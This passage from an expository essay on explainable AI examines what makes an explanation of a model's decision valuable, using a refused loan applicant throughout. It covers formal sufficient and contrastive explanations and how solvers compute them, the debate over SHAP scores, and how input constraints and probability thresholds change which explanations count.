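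### Measuring what an explanation is worth to its listener

Achinstein refused to put a number on an answer's pertinence, but Harding and colleagues come close to doing so by asking how much the explanation helps the listener.

The listener knows that some fact is true but not what caused it, and assigns a probability to each possible causal situation. A situation consists of a causal model M, which describes how things depend on one another, and a setting u of the background conditions. The listener must also choose an action a, whose reward R(a, M, u) depends on the true situation. An explanation m of the form "because X" then affects the listener in three steps.

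1. A literal listener discards every situation in which X was not a cause of the fact.
2. A speaker who knows the true situation anticipates this, and picks the message that will lead the listener to the best action, minus the cost of producing and understanding the message.
3. A pragmatic listener considers why the speaker chose this message over the others, and draws conclusions from that too.

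The value of the explanation is the listener's expected reward after hearing it, minus the expected reward without it:

Goodness(m, M, u) = Σₐ π(a | m) · R(a, M, u) − Σₐ π₀(a) · R(a, M, u)

Here π(a | m) is the probability that the pragmatic listener takes action a after hearing m, and π₀(a) is the probability of that action without any explanation. The result can be negative, which means the speaker would have done better to give no explanation.

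In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who also has a thatched roof, asks why. He thinks it equally likely that such fires result from thatch alone, from drought alone, from either one, or only from both together. In fact it takes both. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of the four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But Bob is deciding whether to replace his roof, and only the answer about thatch settles that.

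In this example, replacing the roof always scores 0, while keeping it scores 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. Bob takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected reward), where β measures how reliably he picks the better-looking option. If β is 1 and he takes words literally, he replaces the roof with probability 62% before he hears anything, 73% after hearing about the thatch and 58% after hearing about the drought. The drought answer is true, but it leaves him slightly worse off than hearing nothing. This effect depends on Bob being fallible. With these payoffs, if he always chose the better-looking option, he would replace the roof whatever he heard, and neither answer would affect his reward.

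The refused applicant's choice works the same way. Suppose approval is worth 10 points to her. She loses 2 points if she raises her recorded income, whether by working more hours or by having someone certify her freelance earnings, and another 2 if she finds a guarantor. She cannot undo the default. Without an explanation she would do nothing and score 0.

| What the lender tells her | What she does | Outcome | Value to her |
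|---|---|---|---|
| "Your income is too low" | Raises her income | Refusal | −2 |
| "You need a higher income and a guarantor" | Does both | Approval | 10 − 4 = 6 |

"Your income is too low" is true and states a sufficient reason, but the applicant would have been better off not hearing it. The other sufficient reason, that she has defaulted and has no guarantor, is no more helpful. If she hears only that, she finds a guarantor, the model refuses her again, and she loses 2.

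The applicant may have good reason to raise only her income. If p is the probability that a higher income alone will be enough, raising it is worth 10p − 2 to her, whereas also finding a guarantor is worth a certain 6. So she should skip the guarantor only if she is more than 80% sure that she doesn't need one. The letter can make her that sure. Harding and colleagues give the example of Bob, who arrives late to meet Charlie and finds him cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason and wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. When Alice tells him only "because you were late", Bob concludes that the birthday doesn't matter, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. The applicant can reason in the same way from a letter that mentions only her income.

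Bob is right to trust Alice because every speaker in this account knows the whole situation and wants to help. But a lender may have sent a reason only because it was the shortest.

A letter's value also depends on what the applicant would have done without it. If she was already planning to raise her income and find a guarantor, the fuller letter is worth nothing to her. The letter about income leaves her 8 worse off if it persuades her to drop the guarantor, because she ends up with −2 instead of 6.

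Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener will do with the answer. Harding and colleagues model this with a "manipulation game", in which the listener picks one factor to change and scores according to how often the change would alter the outcome across all possible circumstances. In the lender's model, with the sixteen inputs equally likely, changing income alters the decision in twelve of them, changing the default record or the guarantor alters it in four each, and changing the postcode alters it in none. So a lender that knew nothing about its reader should cite income. That is reasonable general advice, but it produces the letter that leaves this applicant worse off by 2.

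Psychology experiments give the account some support. They have found that people tend to cite the rarer of two causes when an outcome requires both, and the more common one when either would have been enough. The manipulation game predicts both findings. If a fire requires both thatch and drought, replacing the thatch makes a difference only when there is a drought. So where droughts are common and thatch is rare, the thatch is the better thing to change.

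The account also explains why detail can mislead. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it is scarlet" is true, but it suggests that a crimson target wouldn't have worked. Likewise, if the lender's threshold is $3,000 a month, "because you earn $2,940" is a worse explanation than "because you earn less than $3,000", since it leaves the applicant wondering whether $2,960 would be enough.

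Harding and colleagues fit their account to existing findings and don't test it on people who receive explanations of a model. A lender also usually won't know its applicants' payoffs, but with rough estimates it can still identify a letter that would lead an applicant to do only half of what approval requires.

### Several explanations of one output

Explanatory pluralists hold that if the applicant, the officer and the auditor each get a different answer, more than one of those answers can be an explanation.

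They differ over how far to take this. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that no single answer from an automated system can be sure to explain its decision to everyone, and that a real relation between events is not necessary for an explanation and not always sufficient. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) is more cautious. It draws on the view that rival explanations of a phenomenon can each be valuable, one because it shows the causal structure and another because it connects the phenomenon to similar ones with different causes. But it still proposes criteria that every trustworthy explanation should meet, along with benchmarks for what people need in each domain.

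The cautious version is enough for the loan, since all three answers describe the same rule. Harding and colleagues similarly think the physician, the barrister and the others are citing different parts of one causal story about the road death.

Medicine is harder because a patient's questions may not be about the model. Suppose a model flags a scan as suspicious and the patient asks why. A sufficient reason could identify a region of the image that guarantees the flag, an attribution could score each region, and a counterfactual could describe a similar image that the model would have classified as normal. But she may want to know what is causing the shadow on her lung, or why the hospital has a program read scans. The first question calls for a causal explanation of her body and the second for an explanation of the program's purpose, and none of the three methods provides these.

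The counterfactual is the most likely to mislead her because it looks like causal information. *How can we trust opaque systems?* accepts that counterfactuals can provide such information when they correspond to interventions. But brightening a patch of pixels is an intervention on the image and has no effect on the patient's lung.

The methods can still be useful to patients. Someone deciding whether to ask for a second opinion has good reason to find out what in the image led to the model's output. But the hospital also needs a doctor who can answer the other questions, and it shouldn't present a fact about the image as a fact about the illness.

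### Would any satisfying story do?

If an explanation is good when it suits its audience, a comforting lie might seem to be a good explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* asks why we shouldn't offer oncologists a "hypnotizing explanation" if the only aim is to get more of them to trust a program's diagnoses.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a similar objection to van Fraassen in 1987. They argued that he places no limits on the relevance relation, so one could define a relation of "astral influence" and then explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the stars and planets.

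Van Fraassen says that context selects only among factors that are already scientifically relevant, which excludes the planets. But this mostly leaves it to science to determine which factors are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his account offers little guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something.

A trained model is an easier case than nature, because its function determines what can affect the output. Once the audience has chosen a question, the model determines which answers are true. If the applicant asks which changes would bring approval, her preferences have no further influence on which answers are correct. Hempel could accept this, since he would have a problem only if two people asked exactly the same question and the same statement explained the output to one but not the other. In the loan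 case, people differ only in which question they ask and which true answers are worth their time.

The reply is weaker when people don't know what to ask. An applicant won't ask about a guarantor if they have never heard that one can help, or about their postcode if they don't suspect that it matters. Harding and colleagues leave the same gap, because they assume a listener who already knows which factors exist and is unsure only how they are related. They acknowledge, though, that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a factor the listener hadn't considered. A lender that answers only the question it receives can therefore be truthful and still leave out what the applicant needed to know.

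People may also be satisfied with a false answer, as an applicant might be with the invented reason "employment stability". The reply shows that the answer is false, but if she is satisfied, she has no reason to check.

Measuring the payoff doesn't fully solve this, because the formula counts only what happens to the listener, whether or not the message is true. Suppose the letter reads "We lend only to people who have both a higher income and a guarantor." That is false, since a clean record would do in place of the guarantor. The applicant acts just as she would have if told the truth, and gains the same 6. But if her sister, who has a low income and a clean record, relies on the same letter, she will spend 2 on a guarantor she doesn't need. Because a letter can be useful to one reader and still be false, someone has to check it against the model, and the applicant can't do that herself.

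## Computing a reason that guarantees the output

A program can check the lender's claim that certain facts in the applicant's file were enough for the refusal. It searches for a counterexample, an input that shares those facts but that the model approves. If none exists among all the inputs the model could receive, the claim is true. The lender can also use this check to find such claims.

### A definition and an algorithm

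Write v for the applicant's input, vᵢ for the value of feature i in that input, and κ(v) for the model's output. A set S of features is sufficient for the output if:

for every x in F, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

If S is sufficient, we can change any of the features outside it, alone or together, and the model will still give the same output. A sufficient set is a sufficient reason if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. The applicant's two sufficient reasons are {I=0} and {D=0, G=0}. The first is shorter, but both qualify because removing any value from either set would make it insufficient.

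The 2018 paper in which Ignatiev and colleagues proposed these explanations gives a short procedure for computing one. The procedure uses a solver, a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist.

1. Start with all the values in the applicant's input.
2. Pick one value, set it aside, and ask the solver for an input that has the remaining values but a different output.
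3. If there is no such input, delete the value for good. If there is one, put the value back.
4. Repeat until every value has had its turn.

Here is the procedure on the refused applicant, testing the features in the order I, D, G, P.

| Value tested | Values still fixed | Could the model approve? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I=0 | D=0, G=0, P=1 | No | Delete |
| D=0 | G=0, P=1 | Yes, if I=1 and D=1 | Keep |
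| G=0 | D=0, P=1 | Yes, if I=1 and G=1 | Keep |
| P=1 | D=0, G=0 | No | Delete |

The result is {D=0, G=0}. In the order D, G, I, P, the procedure deletes D=0 and then G=0, because I=0 still guarantees the refusal. It must keep I=0, since the model approves someone from area A with a high income and a clean record. Then it deletes P=1, which leaves {I=0}.

One pass is enough because fixing extra values never breaks a guarantee. If fixing G=0 and P=1 without D=0 doesn't guarantee the refusal, then fixing only G=0 doesn't guarantee it either. The procedure therefore never needs to recheck a value it has kept.

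The reason found depends on the order of testing. Of the 24 possible orders for this applicant, the eight that test income before both the default record and the guarantor produce {D=0, G=0}, and the other sixteen produce {I=0}. Someone at the lender chooses the order, perhaps without realising that it determines the explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that tells handwritten ones from threes. When they tested pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the procedure deleted the top of the image and kept a patch at the bottom. That patch guaranteed the output, but they concede that it gives a reader little idea why the image counts as a one. Testing the pixels farthest from the centre first gave a result they thought people might find more reasonable.

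### What would have to change

Neither of the applicant's sufficient reasons tells her how to get the loan. For that she needs a contrastive explanation, which has a similar definition. A set Y of features can change the output if:

there is an x in F such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

Y is a contrastive explanation if no smaller set inside it can do the same. No single change would get this applicant approved, but two pairs of changes would, so her contrastive explanations are {I, D} and {I, G}.

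Her sufficient reasons are {I} and {D, G}, and her contrastive explanations are {I, D} and {I, G}. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. The minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations are {I}, because I is in both, and {D, G}, which takes one feature from each. These are the two sufficient reasons. To hit both sufficient reasons, a set must contain I and either D or G, which gives the two contrastive explanations.

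Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this always holds, building on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults. Suppose a set S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Then we can change the output by changing the features in Y while keeping S fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, suppose S is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with the applicant's on S but gets a different output. The features on which the two inputs differ are all outside S, and they must include a contrastive explanation, so S shares no feature with that explanation. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the minimal sets of this kind are the sufficient reasons. A program that has listed all the contrastive explanations can derive all the sufficient reasons,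 or the reverse, without querying the model again.

A contrastive explanation guarantees only that one altered input would get a different output if every other feature kept its present value. Other features may also have changed by the time the applicant reapplies. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, add a list of the features that must keep their present values for the new output to be certain. They find a contrastive explanation and a matching altered input, then run the deletion procedure on that input without testing the changed features. The list consists of the other features that the procedure does not remove.

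For our applicant, the altered input has I=1 and G=1, and the procedure deletes both D=0 and P=1. The lender can therefore promise that a higher income and a guarantor will bring approval under the current rule, whatever happens to her default record and wherever she lives. Another applicant, who has a high income, a default and no guarantor, needs only to find a guarantor. But the procedure keeps I=1 in her case, so the promise no longer holds if she reduces her working hours in the meantime and her income is no longer high.

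### Whether postcode mattered

An auditor can also use these lists to check whether a feature is relevant to an output. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason or, equivalently by the duality, in at least one contrastive explanation. Postcode appears in none of the applicant's sufficient reasons or contrastive explanations, so her address isn't needed to guarantee the refusal, and no minimal set of changes that would have led to approval includes a change of address.

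This result applies to one decision only. Suppose the lender's rule were I ∧ (D ∨ G ∨ P), so that living in area A could substitute for a clean record. The model would still refuse our applicant, and her only sufficient reason would be {I=0}. Postcode would be irrelevant to her refusal, but the model would approve a high earner with a default and no guarantor only if she lived in area A.

To rule that out, the auditor needs a set of features that is sufficient for every possible input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls this a global sufficient reason. For the lender's actual rule, {I, D, G} is one, because those three values always determine the decision. Postcode is outside the set, so it can't change any decision.

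Even a global answer covers only the model's function, not correlations in the training data. The model can still refuse many people from area A because incomes there are low. The training algorithm may also have selected income partly because income correlated with something about neighbourhoods in past lending. No analysis of κ can detect either, because κ contains no record of where people live or of the training cases. The auditor would have to examine those cases and compare refusal rates across areas.

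### The cost of a guarantee

The deletion procedure calls the solver once for each feature, so four times for the lender and 784 times for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is much harder. Ignatiev and colleagues gave a method for that as well in 2018, and it makes use of hitting sets:

1. Propose the smallest set of features that hits every set collected so far. At the start there are none, so propose the empty set.
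2. Ask the solver for a counterexample to the claim that the proposed set is sufficient.
3. If there is one, collect the set of features on which it differs from the applicant's input, and go back to the first step. If there is none, stop.

For the refused applicant, the empty set fails because the model approves someone with a high income and a clean record, so the method collects {I, D}. It might try {D} next, which also fails because someone with a default, a high income and a guarantor gets a loan, so the method collects {I, G}. The smallest set that shares a feature with both is {I}, which passes.

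With many features, the number of rounds can grow exponentially. According to Bassan and colleagues' summary of earlier results, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so no known method is fast in every case. For neural networks, the problem is in a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Finding an irreducible reason for a tree, however, takes only polynomial time.

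An irreducible reason is usually only slightly longer than the smallest one. On a heart-disease dataset with thirteen features, Ignatiev and colleagues' irreducible reasons averaged 8.1 features and their smallest reasons averaged 7.1, but the smallest took nearly seven times as long to compute.

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers among the models for which fast methods exist. He also warns against assuming that decision trees are self-explanatory. A tree for the lender's rule could check the default record first and then income. The path for an applicant with a clean record and a low income would contain both facts, so a letter that copied the path would list her clean record as a reason for refusing her.

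A smallest sufficient reason is especially easy to compute for a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The lender's model is linear, since it approves exactly when 2I + D + G is at least 3. If we fix nothing, the total can be as high as 4. Fixing I at 0 lowers that maximum by 2, and fixing either D or G at 0 lowers it by 1. A refusal is guaranteed once the maximum is below 3, so to fix as few features as possible, we take the largest reduction first. Fixing income alone lowers the maximum to 2, so {I=0} is a smallest sufficient reason.

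Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, prove that this greedy method always finds a smallest reason when a linear model decides a case. Sorting the features dominates its running time. They also cover models that may decline to decide when the total falls in an uncertain range. A reason for declining has to keep the total from going above or below that range, so sorting no longer works and they use a solver.

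### Neural networks as constraints

To use a solver on a neural network, we have to translate the network into constraints. The networks in this work consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant, and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can carry out the lender's rule:

y = max(0, 2I + D + G − 2), with approval if y > 0

The difficulty is the "max", because solvers of this kind work with linear equations and inequalities. Ignatiev and colleagues borrowed an encoding that replaces it with an extra quantity s and a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

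- 2I + D + G − 2 = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then y ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

At least one of y and s must therefore be 0. If the weighted sum is positive, y equals it. If the sum is negative, y is 0 and s equals the sum's absolute value. For the refused applicant, the sum is −2, so y is 0 and s is 2.

To test whether I=0 is sufficient, we add the constraints I=0 and y > 0 and look for a solution. A positive y requires z=0 and therefore s=0, which leaves y = D + G − 2. Since D and G are at most 1, y cannot be positive. There is no solution, so I=0 guarantees the refusal.

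In a larger network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and every neuron has its own switch. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 combinations of settings, and fifty allow about a million billion. Solvers avoid trying most of these combinations, but the switches are the main reason large networks are slow to explain.

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use interval arithmetic to reduce the solver's work. When they set a feature value aside, they first calculate the range of values each neuron could take. With I=0 and the other features free, the sum inside the lender's neuron lies between −2 and 0, so the output is 0 and no solver is needed. In deeper networks the ranges are too wide, because the calculation treats a neuron's inputs as independent even when they depend on the same features. If the ranges don't settle whether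 the output can change, they may still show that some neurons are always on or always off, and the solver can then leave out the switches for those neurons.

The method cut the total time from 9,171 seconds to 2,513 on twenty images of handwritten digits and a network with six layers of eight neurons. The solver took 0.13 seconds of the new total, so further savings have to come from the other steps. On some smaller networks the method was slower than the original, because calculating the ranges took more time than it saved.

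The table gives average times from three papers of 2026. The computers differed, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

| Model | Features | Time for one sufficient reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a linear model | 4 to 784 | 1.4 to 23 milliseconds (smallest reason) | Fernandes and Rocha |
| Tree ensemble, 50 trees per class | 7 to 60 | 1.5 seconds | Ignatiev and colleagues |
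| Network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons | 7 to 60 | 0.3 seconds, including a contrastive explanation | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Network with 6 layers of 8 neurons | 784 | About 126 seconds | Gomes and colleagues |

It is evidently practical for a lender with a tree ensemble and a few dozen features to compute a sufficient reason for every refusal. The networks are tiny by current standards, with at most 1,121 adjustable parameters in the third row. Gomes and colleagues say they used only small and medium-sized ones because of the computation the solver requires.

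The length of the explanations may be a bigger problem for the lender than the time needed to compute them. In Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the datasets had 27 features on average, and sufficient reasons contained almost 20 features for the networks' outputs and about nine for the tree ensembles'. Contrastive explanations contained about two for both types of model, which is a practical argument for giving applicants contrastive explanations.

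### Checking only a sample

When a model is too large for a solver, we can still run the weaker test on a sample of cases. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, point out that this test is fast for any classifier, since the work for each check grows only with the number of cases multiplied by the number of features. Every set that is sufficient across the whole space passes on the sample, but some insufficient sets also pass, such as P=1 in the auditor's four cases.

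These extra reasons can contradict each other. In those four cases, the model approved everyone with a high income, so I=1 counts as a sufficient reason for approval, just as P=1 does for refusal. A high earner from area A fits both reasons, but the model cannot both approve and refuse her.

Amgoud and colleagues prove that if each explanation consists of facts about the case in question, no method based on samples can always produce an explanation, keep it free of superfluous facts, and also prevent explanations from contradicting each other. They propose methods that tolerate superfluous facts. That seems the right choice for a lender, because an applicant can more easily accept a letter that is too long than one that another customer's letter contradicts.

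### The argument over SHAP

Marques-Silva bases his case for demanding a guarantee on a similar contradiction, in which a tool without guarantees gave an explanation that fit both a declined loan application and an approved one. If the facts in a rejection letter also fit people who got the loan, the applicant can fairly say that they don't explain why she was declined. A sufficient reason can't have this fault, because the model gives the same decision to every applicant the reason fits.

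He and his co-authors direct most of their criticism at SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with three features, in which the output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. The case to explain has feature 1 at 1, feature 2 at 1 and feature 3 at 2. The only sufficient reason is feature 1, and so is the only contrastive explanation, which makes the other two features irrelevant. As SHAP's method reveals the values, the expected output changes like this:

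| Values revealed so far | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.42 |
| Feature 2 | 1.67 |
| Feature 3 | 0.5 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.5 |
| Any set that includes feature 1 | 1 |

Revealing feature 1 lowers the expected output to 1 if feature 3 is still unknown, and raises it to 1 if feature 3 is already known. These changes cancel exactly over the six possible orders, so feature 1 scores 0 even though it alone determines the output. Feature 3 scores −0.5 because revealing it sharply lowers the expected output when feature 1 is still unknown and has no effect once feature 1 is known.

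The effect doesn't depend on this example's strange treatment of class labels as quantities. The decisive feature also scored 0 in Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature model, which has ordinary numbers as outputs. They built further examples in which the output changes smoothly with the inputs.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) keeps the Shapley rule for dividing a payoff but changes the payoff. A set of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the output and 0 if it isn't. If features are added one at a time, a feature's score is the fraction of possible orders in which adding it makes the set sufficient, so irrelevant features always score 0. For the refused loan, income gets 2/3, the default record and the guarantor get 1/6 each, and postcode gets 0. SHAP ranks these features in the same order, so the lender would notice no difference.

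On larger models, the two rankings often disagree. Létoffé and colleagues compared them on eleven datasets, measuring agreement mainly on the top few features. Agreement varied widely even within a dataset. On a standard set of census records, it averaged 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ranged from below 0.1 to 0.96 for individual people. Finding the scores reliable for one person therefore gives a user no grounds for trusting them for the next.

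However, the corrected tool tested sufficiency only on the sample that SHAP had drawn. It is therefore open to the errors that Amgoud and colleagues describe, and comparing SHAP with it doesn't show how accurate SHAP is. Given the auditor's four cases, the tool would attribute the refusal equally to postcode and income. An earlier result also points the other way, because in 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, reported a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP's.

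A deeper problem is that the argument assumes scores should track relevance, which Létoffé and colleagues define in their own way, through sufficient reasons. They call scores misleading if they break the rule that a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The three-feature example therefore counts against SHAP only for someone who already accepts that rule. SHAP instead measures how far each value moves the expected output as the values are revealed. Someone who knew only the value of feature 3 would be right to lower their expectation from 1.42 to 0.5, and the negative score reflects that.

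The critics doubt that this rescues SHAP. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* argues that no interpretation could stop such scores from misleading people, because the features with the largest scores may also play no part in adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change the output. This argument relies on relevance again, because an adversarial example with the fewest necessary alterations is a contrastive explanation with its new values filled in. It does show why relevance matters to people who don't know the theory, such as an applicant who wastes her time trying to improve feature 3 because it has the largest score.

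The critics' case is stronger when they compare SHAP with what its supporters promised. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes an influential earlier paper, which said that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. If "the prediction" means the output for this particular case, the promise is false, because feature 3 scores −0.5 even though no minimal change that alters the output involves it. If it means the model's behaviour in general, the example doesn't contradict the promise, since feature 3 does affect the output when feature 1 is 0. But someone who asks why the model refused her loan will naturally assume the first meaning.

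Defenders of SHAP mostly argue that it is useful. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until someone has perfectly defined what they measure. It agrees that we don't know what a perfect attribution method looks like, but treats this mainly as guidance for future research. A 2025 paper by He and Shaposhnik, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, defends SHAP by citing its extensive use and its contribution to discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many studies that relied on SHAP.

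That answer is hasty, because a record of discoveries is better evidence than popularity, but the record is evidence for a particular use. A scientist can find out that a score is misleading by running an experiment, so a tool that is often right is useful to her. A refused applicant could test the score only by changing her circumstances and applying again.

Researchers outside logic also doubt SHAP, for reasons that don't depend on how relevance is defined. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that the game-theoretic problem SHAP solves doesn't match the purposes people use it for, and advises against it except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

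A lender that already uses SHAP can keep using it and still address the criticism. It can use the scores to choose which features to examine, then check whether the facts it plans to put in the letter are sufficient for the refusal. If a solver can handle the model, that check takes a single call.

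## What the guarantee leaves undecided

A set of facts can pass the solver's check and still be the wrong set to put in a letter. The decision to refuse the applicant has two sufficient reasons, {I=0} and {D=0, G=0}, and the definition doesn't rank them.

### Choosing among several reasons

With only two reasons, the lender could print both. With more features, there can be too many to print. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least ten of twenty conditions, and an applicant meets all twenty. Any ten of the conditions guarantee the approval and no nine do, so there are 184,756 sufficient reasons, all of the same length.

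*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes choosing the best explanation to show a user as a challenge for the field. One response is formal feature attribution, which scores each feature by the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. Our applicant's income, default record and missing guarantor each appear in one of her two reasons, so each scores 1/2, while her postcode appears in neither and scores 0. The paper calls this measure unbiased. But it gives equal weight to a reason that covers eight of the sixteen inputs and one that covers four, and the three tied scores don't help anyone decide what to say in a letter.

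Which reason is better depends on what the reader doubts, which isn't a fact about the model. Length and coverage, the obvious tie-breakers, both favour {I=0}, but a loan officer who suspects that the recorded income is wrong learns little from {I=0}. {D=0, G=0} is more useful to that officer because it shows that the refusal would stand even if someone corrected the income. An officer who thinks the default belongs in another person's file needs {I=0} instead.

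### Inputs that cannot occur

The guarantee covers all sixteen inputs, including any that never occur. Suppose people with a default can never have a guarantor. Then the four inputs with D=0 and G=1 are impossible. Among the other twelve, a default is enough for refusal, because there is never a guarantor to make up for it. The explanation {D=0, G=0} therefore shrinks to {D=0}.

The constraint also changes the advice. One of the applicant's contrastive explanations was {I, G}, meaning that a higher income and a guarantor would bring approval. Under the constraint she can't have a guarantor while the default is on record, so only {I, D} remains. A lender that left out the constraint would be promising her a loan on terms she could not meet.

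Researchers first dealt with this by testing only the inputs that satisfy the constraints. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that a feature the model ignores can then count as a sufficient reason for its decision. Suppose, leaving guarantors aside, that nobody in area A has an income above the threshold. Everyone with P=1 then has I=0, so the model refuses them all, and {P=1} becomes a sufficient reason for refusal even though the model doesn't use postcode.

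They address this by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs that an explanation applies to. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. The example has twelve possible inputs. {P=1} covers four of them, and {I=0} covers those four and another four, so they discard {P=1}.

The comparison can shorten a list of explanations enormously. Cooper and Amgoud describe a model that uses a single feature, whose value is 1 exactly when at least half of the other features are 1. If there are twenty other features and all of them are 1, any ten of them guarantee the output, which gives 184,756 sets. The comparison eliminates them all, because the feature the model uses covers every case they cover.

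Coverage can't distinguish between explanations that apply to exactly the same inputs. If everyone in area A had a low income and everyone elsewhere a high one, {P=1} and {I=0} would cover the same people. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition keeps one of the two but doesn't specify which, so the lender could cite postcode even if the model uses income. An auditor who wants to know which features the model uses should therefore test all sixteen inputs, including those the constraints rule out. The applicant has to live within those constraints and so needs an explanation that respects them.

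Both answers have drawbacks. Comparing coverage is harder than checking sufficiency, and it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are more difficult for solvers. The guarantee also depends on the constraints being true. If one company starts to act as guarantor for people with defaults, {D=0} no longer guarantees the output.

An extreme case shows how much depends on which inputs count as possible. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) describes tasks in which any feature at all is a sufficient explanation, so that every method of explanation passes the test. Something similar would happen if the lender counted only its actual applicants and every file had its own reference number. Only one applicant has hers, so the number would guarantee her refusal. (A comparison of coverage would weed it out.)

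### Reasons too long to read

Sufficient reasons for small neural networks averaged almost twenty features in the experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, and few people would read a letter with twenty reasons in it. As Bassan and colleagues report, critics find exact reasons too rigid, because a single exception anywhere in the input space forces another feature into the explanation. The usual response is to tolerate some exceptions. A set S of features is sufficient with probability δ if:

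Pr(κ(x) = κ(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S) ≥ δ

When δ = 1 and every input is possible, this is ordinary sufficiency. The probabilities below are for the refused applicant and assume that the features we don't fix are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Value fixed | Inputs left | Refused | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 0.625 |
| P=1 | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| D=0 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
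| G=0 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| I=0 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.7, {D=0}, {G=0} and {I=0} each pass, so the lender has three explanations to choose from instead of two. At a threshold of 0.6, the empty set passes because the model refuses most inputs, so by this standard a refusal needs no explanation.

How much shorter the explanations get depends on the data. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) computed the smallest explanations for decision trees. For a tree that detects spam, the average length fell from 7.4 features to 3.7 at a threshold of 95% and to 2.4 at 90%. For a tree trained on census records, it fell only from 6.8 features to 6.2 at 95% and to 5.6 at 90%.

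The lender loses the assurance that the explanation fits only refused applicants. Someone with a default, a high income and a guarantor gets the loan, so a letter that cites only the default would fit her too. Izza and colleagues criticise other tools for this fault. Their own explanations can have it too, although Izza and colleagues compute the probability exactly. Anchor, a popular tool, estimates it from samples, with a default target of 95%. When Izza and colleagues calculated the true figure for Anchor's explanations, using uniformly distributed inputs, it averaged 97% on one dataset and 32% on another.

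The probability also depends on the assumed population of applicants, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. The 0.75 for {D=0} assumes that half of the people with a default have a high income and half have a guarantor, independently of each other. If 80% have each, the probability of refusal falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the explanation fails. If nobody with a default can have a guarantor, the probability rises to 1. A lender that reports such a figure should therefore say which population it used, and its own past applicants would be a more sensible choice than a 50/50 split on every feature.

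Surprisingly, relaxing the guarantee also makes the search harder. The deletion procedure works because fixing an extra value never breaks an exact guarantee, but it can lower a probability. For example, another refused applicant has a low income, a clean record and no guarantor. Her probability of refusal is 0.625 with nothing fixed, and drops to 0.5 if we fix her clean record. The procedure can therefore stop at a set from which no single value can be removed, even though a smaller set inside it would meet the relaxed guarantee. Bassan and colleagues note that finding a truly irreducible set is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the exact version is easy. In practice this may matter little, since the deletion procedure gave Izza and colleagues an irreducible set for at least 96% of the cases they explained with each decision tree.

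Bassan and colleagues prove that the difficulty disappears for global explanations, which average the probability over all inputs. Suppose we pick one applicant at random and then another in the same income band. The lender's model gives both the same decision with probability 0.81. If they also have the same default record, the probability is 0.875, and if they match on the guarantor too, it is 1. Adding features never lowers the average probability, so deletion works again. An auditor could use a global explanation to summarise a large model, but would learn little from it about any one refusal.

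### The class is certain, the confidence is not

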